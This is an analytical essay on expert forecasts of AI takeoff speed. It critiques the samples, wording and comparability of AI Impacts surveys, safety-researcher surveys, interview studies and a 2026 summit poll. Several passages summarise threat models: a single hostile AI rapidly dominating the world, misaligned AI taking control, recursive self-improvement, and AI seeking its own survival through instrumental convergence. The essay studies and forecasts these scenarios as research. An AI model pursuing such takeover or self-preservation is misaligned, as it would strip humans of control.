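AI Impacts asked three questions about the period after HLMI. In one, respondents chose one of five bands for the probability that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further progress, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The other two questions were how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, and that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions, each within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI.

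Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an earlier poll in 2012 and 2013. They surveyed four groups: attendees of conferences on the theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people surveyed, 170 replied. The table gives median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Question | 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
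|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | Not asked | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) | No figure in the summaries |
| Does technological progress speed up dramatically within 2 years of HLMI? | Not asked | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) | No figure in the summaries |
| Within 30 years? | Not asked | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) | No figure in the summaries |
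| Are machines vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI? | 10% (170 polled) | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) | No figure in the summaries |
| Within 30 years? | 75% (170 polled) | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) | No figure in the summaries |

The comparison stops in 2023 because neither Portfolio's account of the December 2024 wave nor the short description in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* includes answers to these questions.

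Differences between the samples explain the fall from 75 to 50 percent between Müller and Bostrom's poll and the 2016 survey better than a large move towards expecting a slower takeoff does. People from the AGI conferences were the largest group in the earlier poll, and they were much more confident than the rest. The 100 most cited authors, who most resemble AI Impacts' respondents, gave medians of 5 percent within 2 years and 50 percent within 30. Only 29 of them replied, so those figures are rough, but they show little sign of a change by 2016. Müller and Bostrom's definitions were also less demanding. Their HLMI only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and their last question was about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, not all.

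### The dates moved and the takeoff answers stayed where they were

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but every takeoff median stayed the same. The only takeoff median that changed over the whole series was the chance of vastly superior machines within 30 years of HLMI, which rose from 50 to 60 percent between 2016 and 2022. That was a small move towards expecting a faster takeoff, and the expected date of HLMI shifted by just one year over the same period.

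So these researchers revised their timelines but not their expectations of what would follow. Their answers don't support the idea that machine-learning researchers moved towards expecting a slow takeoff after 2018. They do give some support to the other half of the claim, that most researchers expect one, at least if "slow" means lasting a long time. The median answers were 10 percent within 2 years and 60 percent within 30. That leaves about a 50 percent chance of a transition lasting between 2 and 30 years, and 40 percent for a longer one or none at all. The typical respondent held roughly the same view in 2016.

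Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial chance. The answers are also more consistent than one might expect. A 20 percent chance of a dramatic speed-up in the first two years implies a 43 percent chance over five years if the yearly chance stays constant, which is within the 41 to 60 percent range that respondents chose for the argument about a five-year explosion.

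The stability is less convincing in the details, partly because few people saw the questions. AI Impacts shows most questions to a random part of the sample to keep the survey short. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, but only about 300 of them answered each takeoff question, fewer than the year before. Random selection keeps these groups unbiased, but they are still small. With 232 answers in 2016 and 299 in 2023, the share of people who thought the explosion argument was at least as likely as not to be correct would need to change by about nine percentage points to be distinguishable from random variation.

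The median for that question was also on a knife-edge. The full spread of answers for 2016, printed in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was as follows:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

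For 2016, the top three rows add up to 50 percent, and so do the bottom two. If a handful of respondents had answered differently, the 2016 median would have been "unlikely", and the series would show a jump by 2022 toward accepting the intelligence explosion argument. Grace and colleagues write that a majority has rated the argument at even odds or better since 2016, but the rounded figures for that year show an exact split.

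Medians of percentages have a related weakness, because people favour round numbers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about human extinction in three slightly different ways, and 41 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version, gave a chance of at least 10 percent. The median was 5 percent for two versions and 10 percent for the other. A modest change in the answers can therefore double the median, or leave it unchanged if it happens elsewhere in the distribution. Portfolio reports that the median for the general version of the extinction question rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024. That may reflect a fairly small change in opinion, but it is a reason not to assume that the takeoff answers stayed the same for a fourth time.

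AI Impacts also asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67 percent said the second half, compared with 56 percent in 2022 and 60 percent in 2023. Most respondents in every wave thought progress had accelerated, but the proportion was highest in 2016, before large language models arrived.

### What the takeoff questions leave out

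None of the questions covers whether weaker AI will transform the world before the strongest systems arrive, which is what Christiano meant by a slow takeoff. They all start from HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task, including plumbing and surgery, better and more cheaply than people. That point would come at the end of most takeoffs.

A researcher who expects the world economy to be doubling every year by the time HLMI arrives might well say that technological progress won't speed up dramatically in the following two years, because it will have sped up already. A researcher who thinks even HLMI would change little would give the same answer. One who expects a sudden leap from an ordinary-looking world would predict a dramatic speedup. A median of 20 percent can't distinguish the first two views, though they call for very different preparations.

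The surveys' 2-year and 30-year marks are also too far apart. Christiano's few years and Davidson's three both fall between them, as would a takeoff of 25 years. The surveys could therefore miss a complete change of opinion from expecting a takeoff of a few years to expecting one of 25.

Respondents gave only a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. This is also strange, because by the time AI overtakes people at the last task, it should have been far ahead at many others for years. Respondents probably pictured HLMI as close to a human worker, and some may have read "vastly better at all professions" as requiring a huge lead in every one.

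Other parts of the survey bear more directly on Christiano's distinction, because they show whether respondents expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, as Chan and colleagues think it may. In 2023 AI Impacts asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by life, physical and social science, with 77. This suggests a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, with most other work transformed before AI research.

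The forecast dates are some evidence against the supposed trend. The same respondents gave even odds that AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, about five years before their date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for four occupations across the waves. The dates for surgeons, retail salespeople and truck drivers were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while the date for AI researchers was earlier. Only the order in which people expected a few jobs to be automated changed, but AI research moved forward relative to other work, which makes the feedback loop more likely to begin before AI has had large effects elsewhere.

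### How much the wording matters

In the 2016 survey, respondents put full automation of labour 75 years after HLMI. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. But the two ought to arrive at about the same time, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left.

Taken literally, those gaps describe an extremely slow takeoff, in which machines outperform everyone at every task and then take two or three generations to master the last job. Hardly any respondents can have meant that. Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gaps unless respondents ignored the instruction. Differences of opinion between the two groups are also an unlikely explanation, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

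Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They note that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents also had to think about four particular jobs and then name one that would be especially hard to automate, which may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". The shift in timelines between 2022 and 2023 was only a fraction of this difference.

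Even with the same definition of HLMI, the wording of the question can change the dates researchers give. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the probability of HLMI by certain years, and the other half for the year by which it would reach certain probabilities. In 2023, the first group gave HLMI even odds of arriving within 34 years, and the second group within 17. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is credible because AI Impacts used both forms each time. Using a different form each year could have created or hidden the entire shift. Even the longer 2023 estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

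Nobody has checked whether the form of the question affects answers about takeoff. AI Impacts fixed the periods at 2 and 30 years and asked only for probabilities. When it asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) this way, researchers gave later dates in every wave than when it asked for a number of years. If the form has the same effect on questions about what happens after HLMI, the surveys make researchers look more inclined towards a slow takeoff than they would if asked how many years they expected it to last, though the size of that effect is unknown.

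Definitions also change when people summarise surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns about framing effects and cites the 69-year gap as an example. But it describes HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is much easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2040. Anyone who compared that date with the 2016 survey's 2061, without noticing that the definitions differ, would conclude that researchers had pushed HLMI back by two decades.

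Changed wording is a smaller problem within the AI Impacts series. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* mentions a few changes since 2016, and AI Impacts says it has kept the questions almost identical, apart from additions and minor edits to some task descriptions. It even kept a mistake from 2016, when the HLMI question used 40 years where other questions used 50, to keep the surveys comparable.

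### Different people each time

AI Impacts draws a new sample for every wave, so it can't tell whether any individual changed their mind. The field has also grown greatly. The group wrote to about 1,600 people in 2016 and about 20,000 in 2023. The median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their main area of AI, so about half had not been working in it when the 2016 survey went out. Newcomers with different views could therefore have offset any changes of mind. Recruiting from six venues instead of two seems to have mattered less. Where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

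Only 15 percent of the people invited replied, which is normal for a survey of this size. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4 percent. To limit bias from nonresponse, AI Impacts in 2023 offered $50 for taking part, described the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress", and sent several reminders. Respondents answered an average of 96 percent of the ordinary questions they saw, and 95 percent of those who began reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about an intelligence explosion.

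The remaining possible source of bias is people who never opened the survey. AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many of them and found that women had replied at about two-thirds of the usual rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84 percent. The second group matters more here, because respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the others. When AI Impacts excluded everyone who had thought even moderately about the social effects of advanced AI, the median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5 percent. These are good checks on the results about dates and extinction, but AI Impacts doesn't describe a similar one for the takeoff questions, which researchers with strong views on feedback loops might be especially keen to answer.

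A bias that grew from one survey to the next would be more worrying than a constant one, and these surveys may have one. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it takes names. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies. If company researchers gradually left the sample, the answers would drift towards the slow view even if nobody changed their mind. The same drift could hide a real move towards the fast view.

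### A standing panel and a small poll

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a project that partly avoids the problem of changing samples. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public. One question about speed describes slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030. On average, the experts gave roughly a quarter of the weight to the rapid scenario, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. But the question measures how far experts expect AI to have come by 2030, so someone who expects a takeoff of a few days in 2045 would give the rapid scenario almost no weight.

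The panel's other results have the same limitation. The median expert thought AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which is compatible with any kind of takeoff that starts late enough. The experts also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave an 81 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30 percent. Portfolio reports that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

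The newest poll is much smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the figures on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors with little human involvement. About 26 percent thought this already existed, 21 percent expected it within two years, 35 percent expected it in 3 to 25 years, and 3 percent said it would never happen. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 70 percent thought superintelligence would need a fundamental breakthrough, while just over half thought the same of AGI.

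With so few respondents, each of these percentages could easily be off by eight or nine points, and Cybernews didn't ask how long takeoff would last. Still, the answers are suggestive. Only 6 percent thought superintelligence already existed, so at least a fifth of the sample must believe that AI systems have begun to improve themselves but that superintelligence has not yet followed. Similarly, 22 percent thought AGI had already arrived, so at least 16 percent must think that a takeoff, as Bostrom defined it, is now under way.

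## Reading surveys and interviews of AI safety and frontier-lab researchers

Most claims of a shift are about people who work on AI risk, but the AI Impacts surveys reached few of them. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) counted six surveys of AI experts and only two of AI safety and governance experts.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) and *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) both surveyed people at organisations concerned with AI safety and governance. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) interviewed safety researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed mostly machine-learning academics, along with a few safety researchers. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field and colleagues interviewed researchers at AI companies and universities.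 In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, polled attendees.

| Study | Fieldwork | Replies | Nearest question to takeoff speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | August 2020 | 75 of 135 | If AI causes an existential catastrophe, how likely is it that a single hostile system quickly became able to dominate the world? | Middle half of answers from 5% to 20%; 69% had lowered their estimate |
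| Bensinger | May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | None | |
| McLean | March 2023 to February 2024 | 17 interviews | None on the standard list, but some interviewees discussed it | 4 thought a "hard takeoff" likely, 1 unlikely |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111; about 1,090 emailed | None among the nine statements of belief | |
| Field and colleagues | August to September 2025 | 25 of 182 | Do you expect an intelligence explosion? | 16 expressed scepticism about explosive growth; no figures for duration |
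| Summit organisers | February 2026 | 59 who agreed to publication | None among the published questions | |

### The only question about changed minds

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that leaves humanity permanently and drastically short of its potential, and to give a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other scenarios". In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. Sixty-nine percent said they had lowered their probability for this scenario since their first year in the field.

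This is the most direct evidence in the six studies that safety researchers moved away from the fast view. But the scenario combines speed with a single system and hostile goals, so a researcher who came to expect several companies to leap ahead together would also have lowered their estimate. The question also assumes a catastrophe, so the answer can fall even if researchers think a fast takeoff is as likely as before.

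Suppose a researcher gives fast takeoff a 30 percent chance, and thinks a fast takeoff would have a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a slow one a 10 percent chance. Fast takeoff then accounts for 15 of the 22 percentage points of total risk, or 68 percent. The researcher then reads about the ways a slow takeoff could go wrong, and raises the risk in that case from 10 to 30 percent. Fast takeoff now accounts for 15 of 36 points, or 42 percent. The researcher would truthfully report a lower probability for "Superintelligence" while still giving fast takeoff a 30 percent chance.

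Something like this probably happened to many respondents, because almost all the alternative scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett similarly warned that respondents might now think other disasters more likely to happen first without finding fast takeoff any less plausible. The 69 percent figure also doesn't show when the change happened, since respondents joined the field in different years and were relying on memory.

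In 2020, respondents on average gave each of the five named scenarios between 15 and 18 percent. Two of the scenarios came from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, in which AI systems spread through society before people lose control of them. Neither requires a sudden jump. "Superintelligence", the fast scenario, received about a third of the probability given to the three scenarios in which badly aligned AI takes control. This is consistent with a community that leaned towards gradual disasters but still considered sudden ones possible. At least one respondent gave "Superintelligence" 70 percent or more.

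"Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 percent, and most of the scenarios that respondents described in that category had no public write-up. So in 2020 the published scenarios left out a good part of what researchers thought might happen, though it isn't clear whether the missing scenarios mostly involved fast or slow takeoff.

Respondents had little confidence in these numbers, giving themselves a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6. One reader also pointed out that the definition of an AI catastrophe included a nuclear war in 2050 that well-designed AI would have prevented if it had been built. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett agreed that their instructions should have been clearer, and asked readers to treat the results as "signposts".

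### Three surveys with no takeoff question

Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, asked how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20 percent. He also asked how likely such a loss is because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30 percent. Either kind of failure could follow a fast or a slow takeoff.

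In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10 percent chance to a permanent and drastic loss from unsolved technical problems. In 2021, 11 of 19 did on a similar question. He thought the difference partly reflected changes in the field, and that his original claim had been too confident. Nobody had asked the researchers in 2017, so the difference could come entirely from a bad guess.

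Bensinger also noticed that people who gave high probabilities of disaster left many more substantive comments than the others, so someone who read only the comments would have thought the group more worried than it was. The forum commenter of 2019 had suspected the opposite of people with short timelines, that they wrote less. However, a high estimate of risk isn't the same as expecting a fast takeoff.

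Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. On the two most closely related to takeoff, 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 27 percent agreed that existing methods can produce it. These statements concern when AGI arrives and how developers build it, not what happens afterward.

Even if it had included a takeoff question, the survey would be a poor guide to the views of safety researchers. Field reports that they made up 9.3 percent of the sample. All four percentages in the career breakdown fit a total of 86 people rather than the full 111, which would mean eight safety researchers rather than ten, and the group's average scores all match what seven answers would produce. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

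Field's results are more useful as a warning about surveys of machine-learning researchers. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. It refers to the idea, basic to the literature on AI risk, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. If so many researchers don't know this idea, many of those who answer questions about an intelligence explosion are probably encountering the argument for one for the first time.

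The organisers of the 2026 summit asked about existential risk, the date of AGI and how the community should use its resources. The median respondent gave a 25 percent chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. The three-year gap between those dates measures uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, not how fast takeoff will be.

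One respondent came closer to the subject in a comment, saying that their dates would have been one to three years earlier for jobs done on a computer, because robots would take longer to develop. That describes an interval between two levels of ability, which is what some people would like takeoff questions to be about, but it is one person's estimate.

The summit survey's answers on spending also don't show a move away from Yudkowsky's scenario. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger that misaligned AI takes over, and 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on the danger that people use AI to seize power. But they were answering a question about the next dollar or hire, and someone who thinks a danger is likely may still think that enough people are working on it.

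In the discussion that followed, a commenter asked Buck Shlegeris for his median time between weak AGI and superintelligence, as a forecasting website defined them. Shlegeris didn't want to spend time on the definitions and worried that the answer might depend on finicky details, but he said his views were close to the AI Futures Project's model. So even someone who has written about takeoff and discusses it publicly may not give a number that a survey could use.

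### What safety researchers said when interviewed

McLean asked each of 17 interviewees to describe the first human-level AI, the most likely way AI could cause a catastrophe, and how the safety community might prevent one. Some of the conversations touched on takeoff speed. McLean used "hard takeoff" to mean going from AI that can do AI research to superintelligence within months, days or hours, a range that overlaps Bostrom's moderate and fast categories.

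Four interviewees thought a hard takeoff likely, though they differed on how hard it would be, and one thought it unlikely. The other 12 can't be counted on either side. McLean warns that "four respondents held this view" means at least four did and thought it important enough to raise, so the number who thought a hard takeoff likely could be anywhere from 4 to 16. People who expect one may also be more likely to mention it, since it affects so much else in their thinking.

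McLean's account includes only two estimates of how long the transition would take. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, expected between several months and a couple of years. David Krueger, who later co-authored the 2025 interviews, found it highly plausible that it would take less than a month. He meant the change from a world with plenty of very smart AI but no revolution in society to one with superhuman systems out of control. He gave recursive self-improvement as one possible cause. He also mentioned international tensions that lead governments to abandon safeguards, and AI systems that suddenly gain access to computing power or robots. In those cases the world could change quickly without a matching jump in AI ability.

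Richard Ngo described something closer to the slow view. AI does far better at short tasks than long ones, so he expected it to publish theoretical physics papers before it could work on its own for a month. Weaker AI would then have some striking effects before the first human-level system, though physics papers fall far short of a doubling of world output.

### Twenty-five interviews about automating AI research

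Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the people best placed to see an intelligence explosion begin: seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics (five of them PhD students), three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits.

Field and colleagues found seven of their 25 participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts made at MATS, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. The team asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which should have broadened the range of opinion, but didn't report which participants came through which route. If most of the company researchers came through a safety programme and most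 of the academics through technical workshops, recruitment could explain some of the difference between the two groups.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered 14 main questions. One asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, which the interviewers described as a process that would eventually no longer need people. AI Impacts had specified a tenfold speed-up within five years, but Field and colleagues gave no pace, so participants could have said yes whether they expected the process to take ten days or ten years.

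Severin Field read the transcripts and drew up the list of themes alone. He and his co-authors used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants into categories for the charts. They gave it one transcript at a time and let it mark a participant's position as unclear. They don't report having a second person code the interviews independently, so readers can't tell how often another coder would have disagreed.

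The coding may also have made the split between academic and company researchers look clearer than it was. Field and colleagues published one example prompt, which included the participant's type of organisation, and they say they adapted similar prompts for the other charts. Claude may therefore have had this information when it classified the answers. If it had learned the common belief that academics are more sceptical, it could have classified ambiguous answers accordingly. Leaving the affiliation out of the prompts would have been an easy way to avoid this.

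#### The path to automated research

Participants largely agreed about the early stages. Seventeen described AI that first helps with programming, then takes over parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects without people. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas for them, and often expected the ideas to be harder. Two of these fifteen thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad ones, because an AI system can easily produce many ideas.

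The researchers disagreed about whether further progress would require a conceptual breakthrough. Those at the leading companies mostly thought steady improvements would be enough. Academics' views varied more, and several saw obstacles that would need a breakthrough. But opinions didn't split strictly by affiliation. One professor thought that, with enough computing power, nothing would stop AI from doing a PhD student's work, because much of that work is searching through possible settings for a model.

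The chart behind this finding places only a handful of people in each group, and the text gives no counts. Suppose six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path. If affiliation made no difference, a split at least that wide in the same direction would still occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. The interviews can help explain why some researchers in companies and universities hold the views they do, but they can't measure how much views differ between the two groups.

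#### How fast things would go afterwards

A researcher can see a clear path to automated research without expecting a fast takeoff. Someone who thinks steady improvements will be enough could expect small steps the whole way. One company participant did, and objected to the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will one day suddenly work. That participant thought the change would be gradual and visible. A researcher who thinks a breakthrough is missing may expect progress to jump when somebody finds it, so some of the doubtful academics could be closer to Yudkowsky about jumps than the confident company researchers are.

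None of the four charts groups participants by how fast a takeoff they expect. Field and colleagues report that participants' predictions diverged about what happens after AI can do research on its own, and that participants differed widely on when an explosion might happen and how quickly. They don't give a typical duration or say how many participants expected an explosion. Their conclusion that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth is based on Field's reading of the transcripts.

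Some people who had worked at leading AI companies shared that scepticism. In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. At least two of those 16 had worked at a leading AI company, since only 14 of the 25 participants never had. The constraint they mentioned most often was computing power, in 11 interviews, while five mentioned data. Most of the doubters did not rule out an explosion. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

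The answers about who will get to use such systems are more relevant to takeoff as Christiano defined it. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, ten expected companies to reserve AI that can do AI research for internal use, four expected them to release it, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The abstract reports that 17 of 25 expected systems like these to be increasingly reserved for internal use, so the number depends on how one counts the conditional answers. Participants reasoned that selling access would help competitors, and that scarce computing power might be worth more in a company's own research than in serving customers.

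If they are right, AI capabilities could advance well before their effects appear outside the companies. One participant, a forecasting researcher, said that widespread internal-only use of very advanced systems would be a sign of fast takeoff. Others doubted that companies could afford this, since they need revenue to satisfy investors. One expected companies to sell cheaper, weaker models trained from the internal ones, which would spread some of the effects early.

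#### Why companies and universities might differ

Researchers at the companies said they regularly talked about recursive self-improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged it. One thought they were confident mainly because they had seen first-hand that earlier arguments against rapid progress were wrong. Academics described a culture, formed partly by decades of failed promises about AI, in which criticism is seen as a sign of competence. Some participants talked about what people feel able to say in universities, which could affect what gets published.

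Experience can't explain the whole difference, because people choose where to work. Participants at the companies said that strong believers often leave universities to join them. Company researchers might therefore expect faster progress than academics even if their work hadn't changed anyone's mind. The more sceptical participants added that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors rather than to reviewers, as academics do.

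The divide may also be partly geographic. A professor at a Chinese university said that people on the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared mainly about useful products. Several participants with European backgrounds described similar doubts at home. Field and colleagues call this evidence speculative. But they defined "frontier" companies as five American-owned ones, so their comparison can't separate the effect of working at a leading company from the effect of living in Silicon Valley.

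### Who is missing from the samples

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) points out that surveys can make AI experts look more worried than they are, because the least speculative people may think the whole subject silly and never reply. Surveys of safety researchers have a similar problem even if everyone replies, because few people join the field unless they already take the danger seriously.

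One commenter made this criticism of the 2026 summit in detail. The commenter said that the organisers had selected guests whose beliefs matched a particular circle within effective altruism, and that this circle accounted for perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The commenter also objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with this circle, given them memos by some of its central members, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe.

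An organiser accepted that a meeting on existential risk would draw people who worry about it, but doubted that the memos had much influence. The organisers recommended some memos at first but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of their own picks then ranked low. The organiser didn't have complete data, but thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos or the full agenda. This is a fair answer to the complaint about memos, but not to the one about invitations, which matters more for takeoff because a weekend's reading is unlikely to change a long-held view about speed.

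A second commenter named five groups that the circle leaves out or represents badly: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, machine learning academics, researchers who study societies of AI systems, and people around Anthropic. The commenter suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the majority view, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score. Someone who had attended thought that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented.

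A third complaint was that people who think AGI is far away seldom become leaders in AI safety, and that those who worry mainly about present-day harms call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend such a meeting. This would bias the summit's AGI forecasts towards early dates, but its effect on views about takeoff is harder to guess.

MIRI's absence from McLean's interviews has a more predictable effect, because its researchers are the best-known defenders of the fast view. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted MIRI, and its staff made up about 15 percent of the people Bensinger wrote to. McLean invited several MIRI researchers, but none was available, which was especially awkward because many of the 17 interviewees criticised the institute. McLean therefore probably found fewer people who expected a hard takeoff than a balanced sample would have included.

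Other studies also lack company researchers. None of Bensinger's respondents gave DeepMind as their affiliation, although he had sent the survey there. Field and colleagues interviewed some company researchers, but 157 of the 182 people they invited gave no interview. Those who took part had agreed to spend up to an hour discussing the automation of their own work, so people who found the subject tedious or too sensitive had good reason to decline.

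### Can any two studies be compared over time?

The August 2020 survey of risk scenarios and the February 2026 summit survey reached the most similar people. Both sets of organisers approached leading people in AI safety and governance, but the first asked how a catastrophe would happen and the second asked how likely one was. The questions in Bensinger's 2021 survey were closer to those in the summit survey, and the results were similar, with medians of 20 and 30 percent in Bensinger's survey and 25 percent in the summit survey. But Bensinger asked about a future drastically worse than it could have been, while the summit organisers asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Even if the wording had been identical, the comparison would cover only risk, not takeoff.

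Both sets of interviews covered the feedback loop in AI research, but the difference in method is enough to explain the apparent move towards the slow view between them. Of the five people who gave McLean a view on hard takeoff, four thought it likely. A year and a half after McLean's last interview, 16 of 25 participants gave Field and colleagues reasons for doubting explosive growth. McLean interviewed safety researchers, some of whom brought up the subject themselves. Field and colleagues raised it with everyone, asked which parts they doubted, and included nine academics and three people from other technology firms. A participant could also give a reason for doubt and still think an explosion likely.

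Comparing these studies therefore can't show whether safety researchers or company researchers have changed their expectations about takeoff. The closest measure of change is the 69 percent who remembered lowering their probability for "Superintelligence", but they answered in August 2020, before the language models that have since given people new reasons to change their minds in either direction.

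## Finding where fast-takeoff scenarios may be held back from publication

A takeoff scenario is a written story, model or argument about how a takeoff might unfold. Before it can influence anybody, its author has to hold a view about takeoff, decide to voice it, write it up, and get it past whoever controls publication. Other people then have to read and cite it. Any of these five stages could stop more fast-takeoff scenarios than slow ones.

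The publication ratio is the chance that someone who expects a slow takeoff publishes a scenario, divided by the same chance for someone who expects a fast one. If people with the slow view were 25 percent more likely to get through each of the middle three stages, the ratio would be about 1.95 (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25), so biases too small for anyone to notice could nearly double it. The ratio stays at 1 if both groups are equally discouraged, however strongly.

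The table grades the evidence for each stage as documented if a written policy or a dated exchange shows the pressure at work, anecdotal if individuals report the pressure, and conjectured if somebody has only suggested it.

| Stage | Is there pressure against publishing or believing takeoff scenarios? | Does it fall more heavily on fast ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a view | Anecdotal | Anecdotal |
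| Voicing it | Anecdotal | Conjectured |
| Writing it up | Documented | Anecdotal |
| Getting it accepted | Anecdotal | Conjectured |
| Being read and cited | Anecdotal | Conjectured |

### Holding a view

Most AI researchers may have no opinion about takeoff to suppress. A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that the majority even think about AI that automates AI research. If the student is right, we can't treat most researchers' silence as evidence that they privately expect a fast takeoff.

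Published arguments also affect what people believe. In *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a discussion on LessWrong (a forum popular with AI safety researchers), someone asked why nobody had properly answered the two works of February 2018 after fourteen months. The questioner said that the longer there was no response, the less likely they thought it was that believers in fast takeoff were right. This is reasonable if a good reply would be quick to write. If it would take months, people who reason this way will mistake a shortage of essays for a shortage of people who believe in fast takeoff.

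Similarly, a researcher in the discussion basically accepted the arguments for slow takeoff but hadn't fully moved to that view, because many people still expected a fast one. Even so, most of the researcher's work had begun to assume continuous takeoff, since they had no model of their own that predicted anything else.

In a separate exchange, someone who disagreed with Christiano's essay thought people had moved away from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios partly out of optimism, but more because those two had stopped arguing for them while Christiano kept writing detailed posts. In this critic's view, his position prevailed because there were no visible counterarguments.

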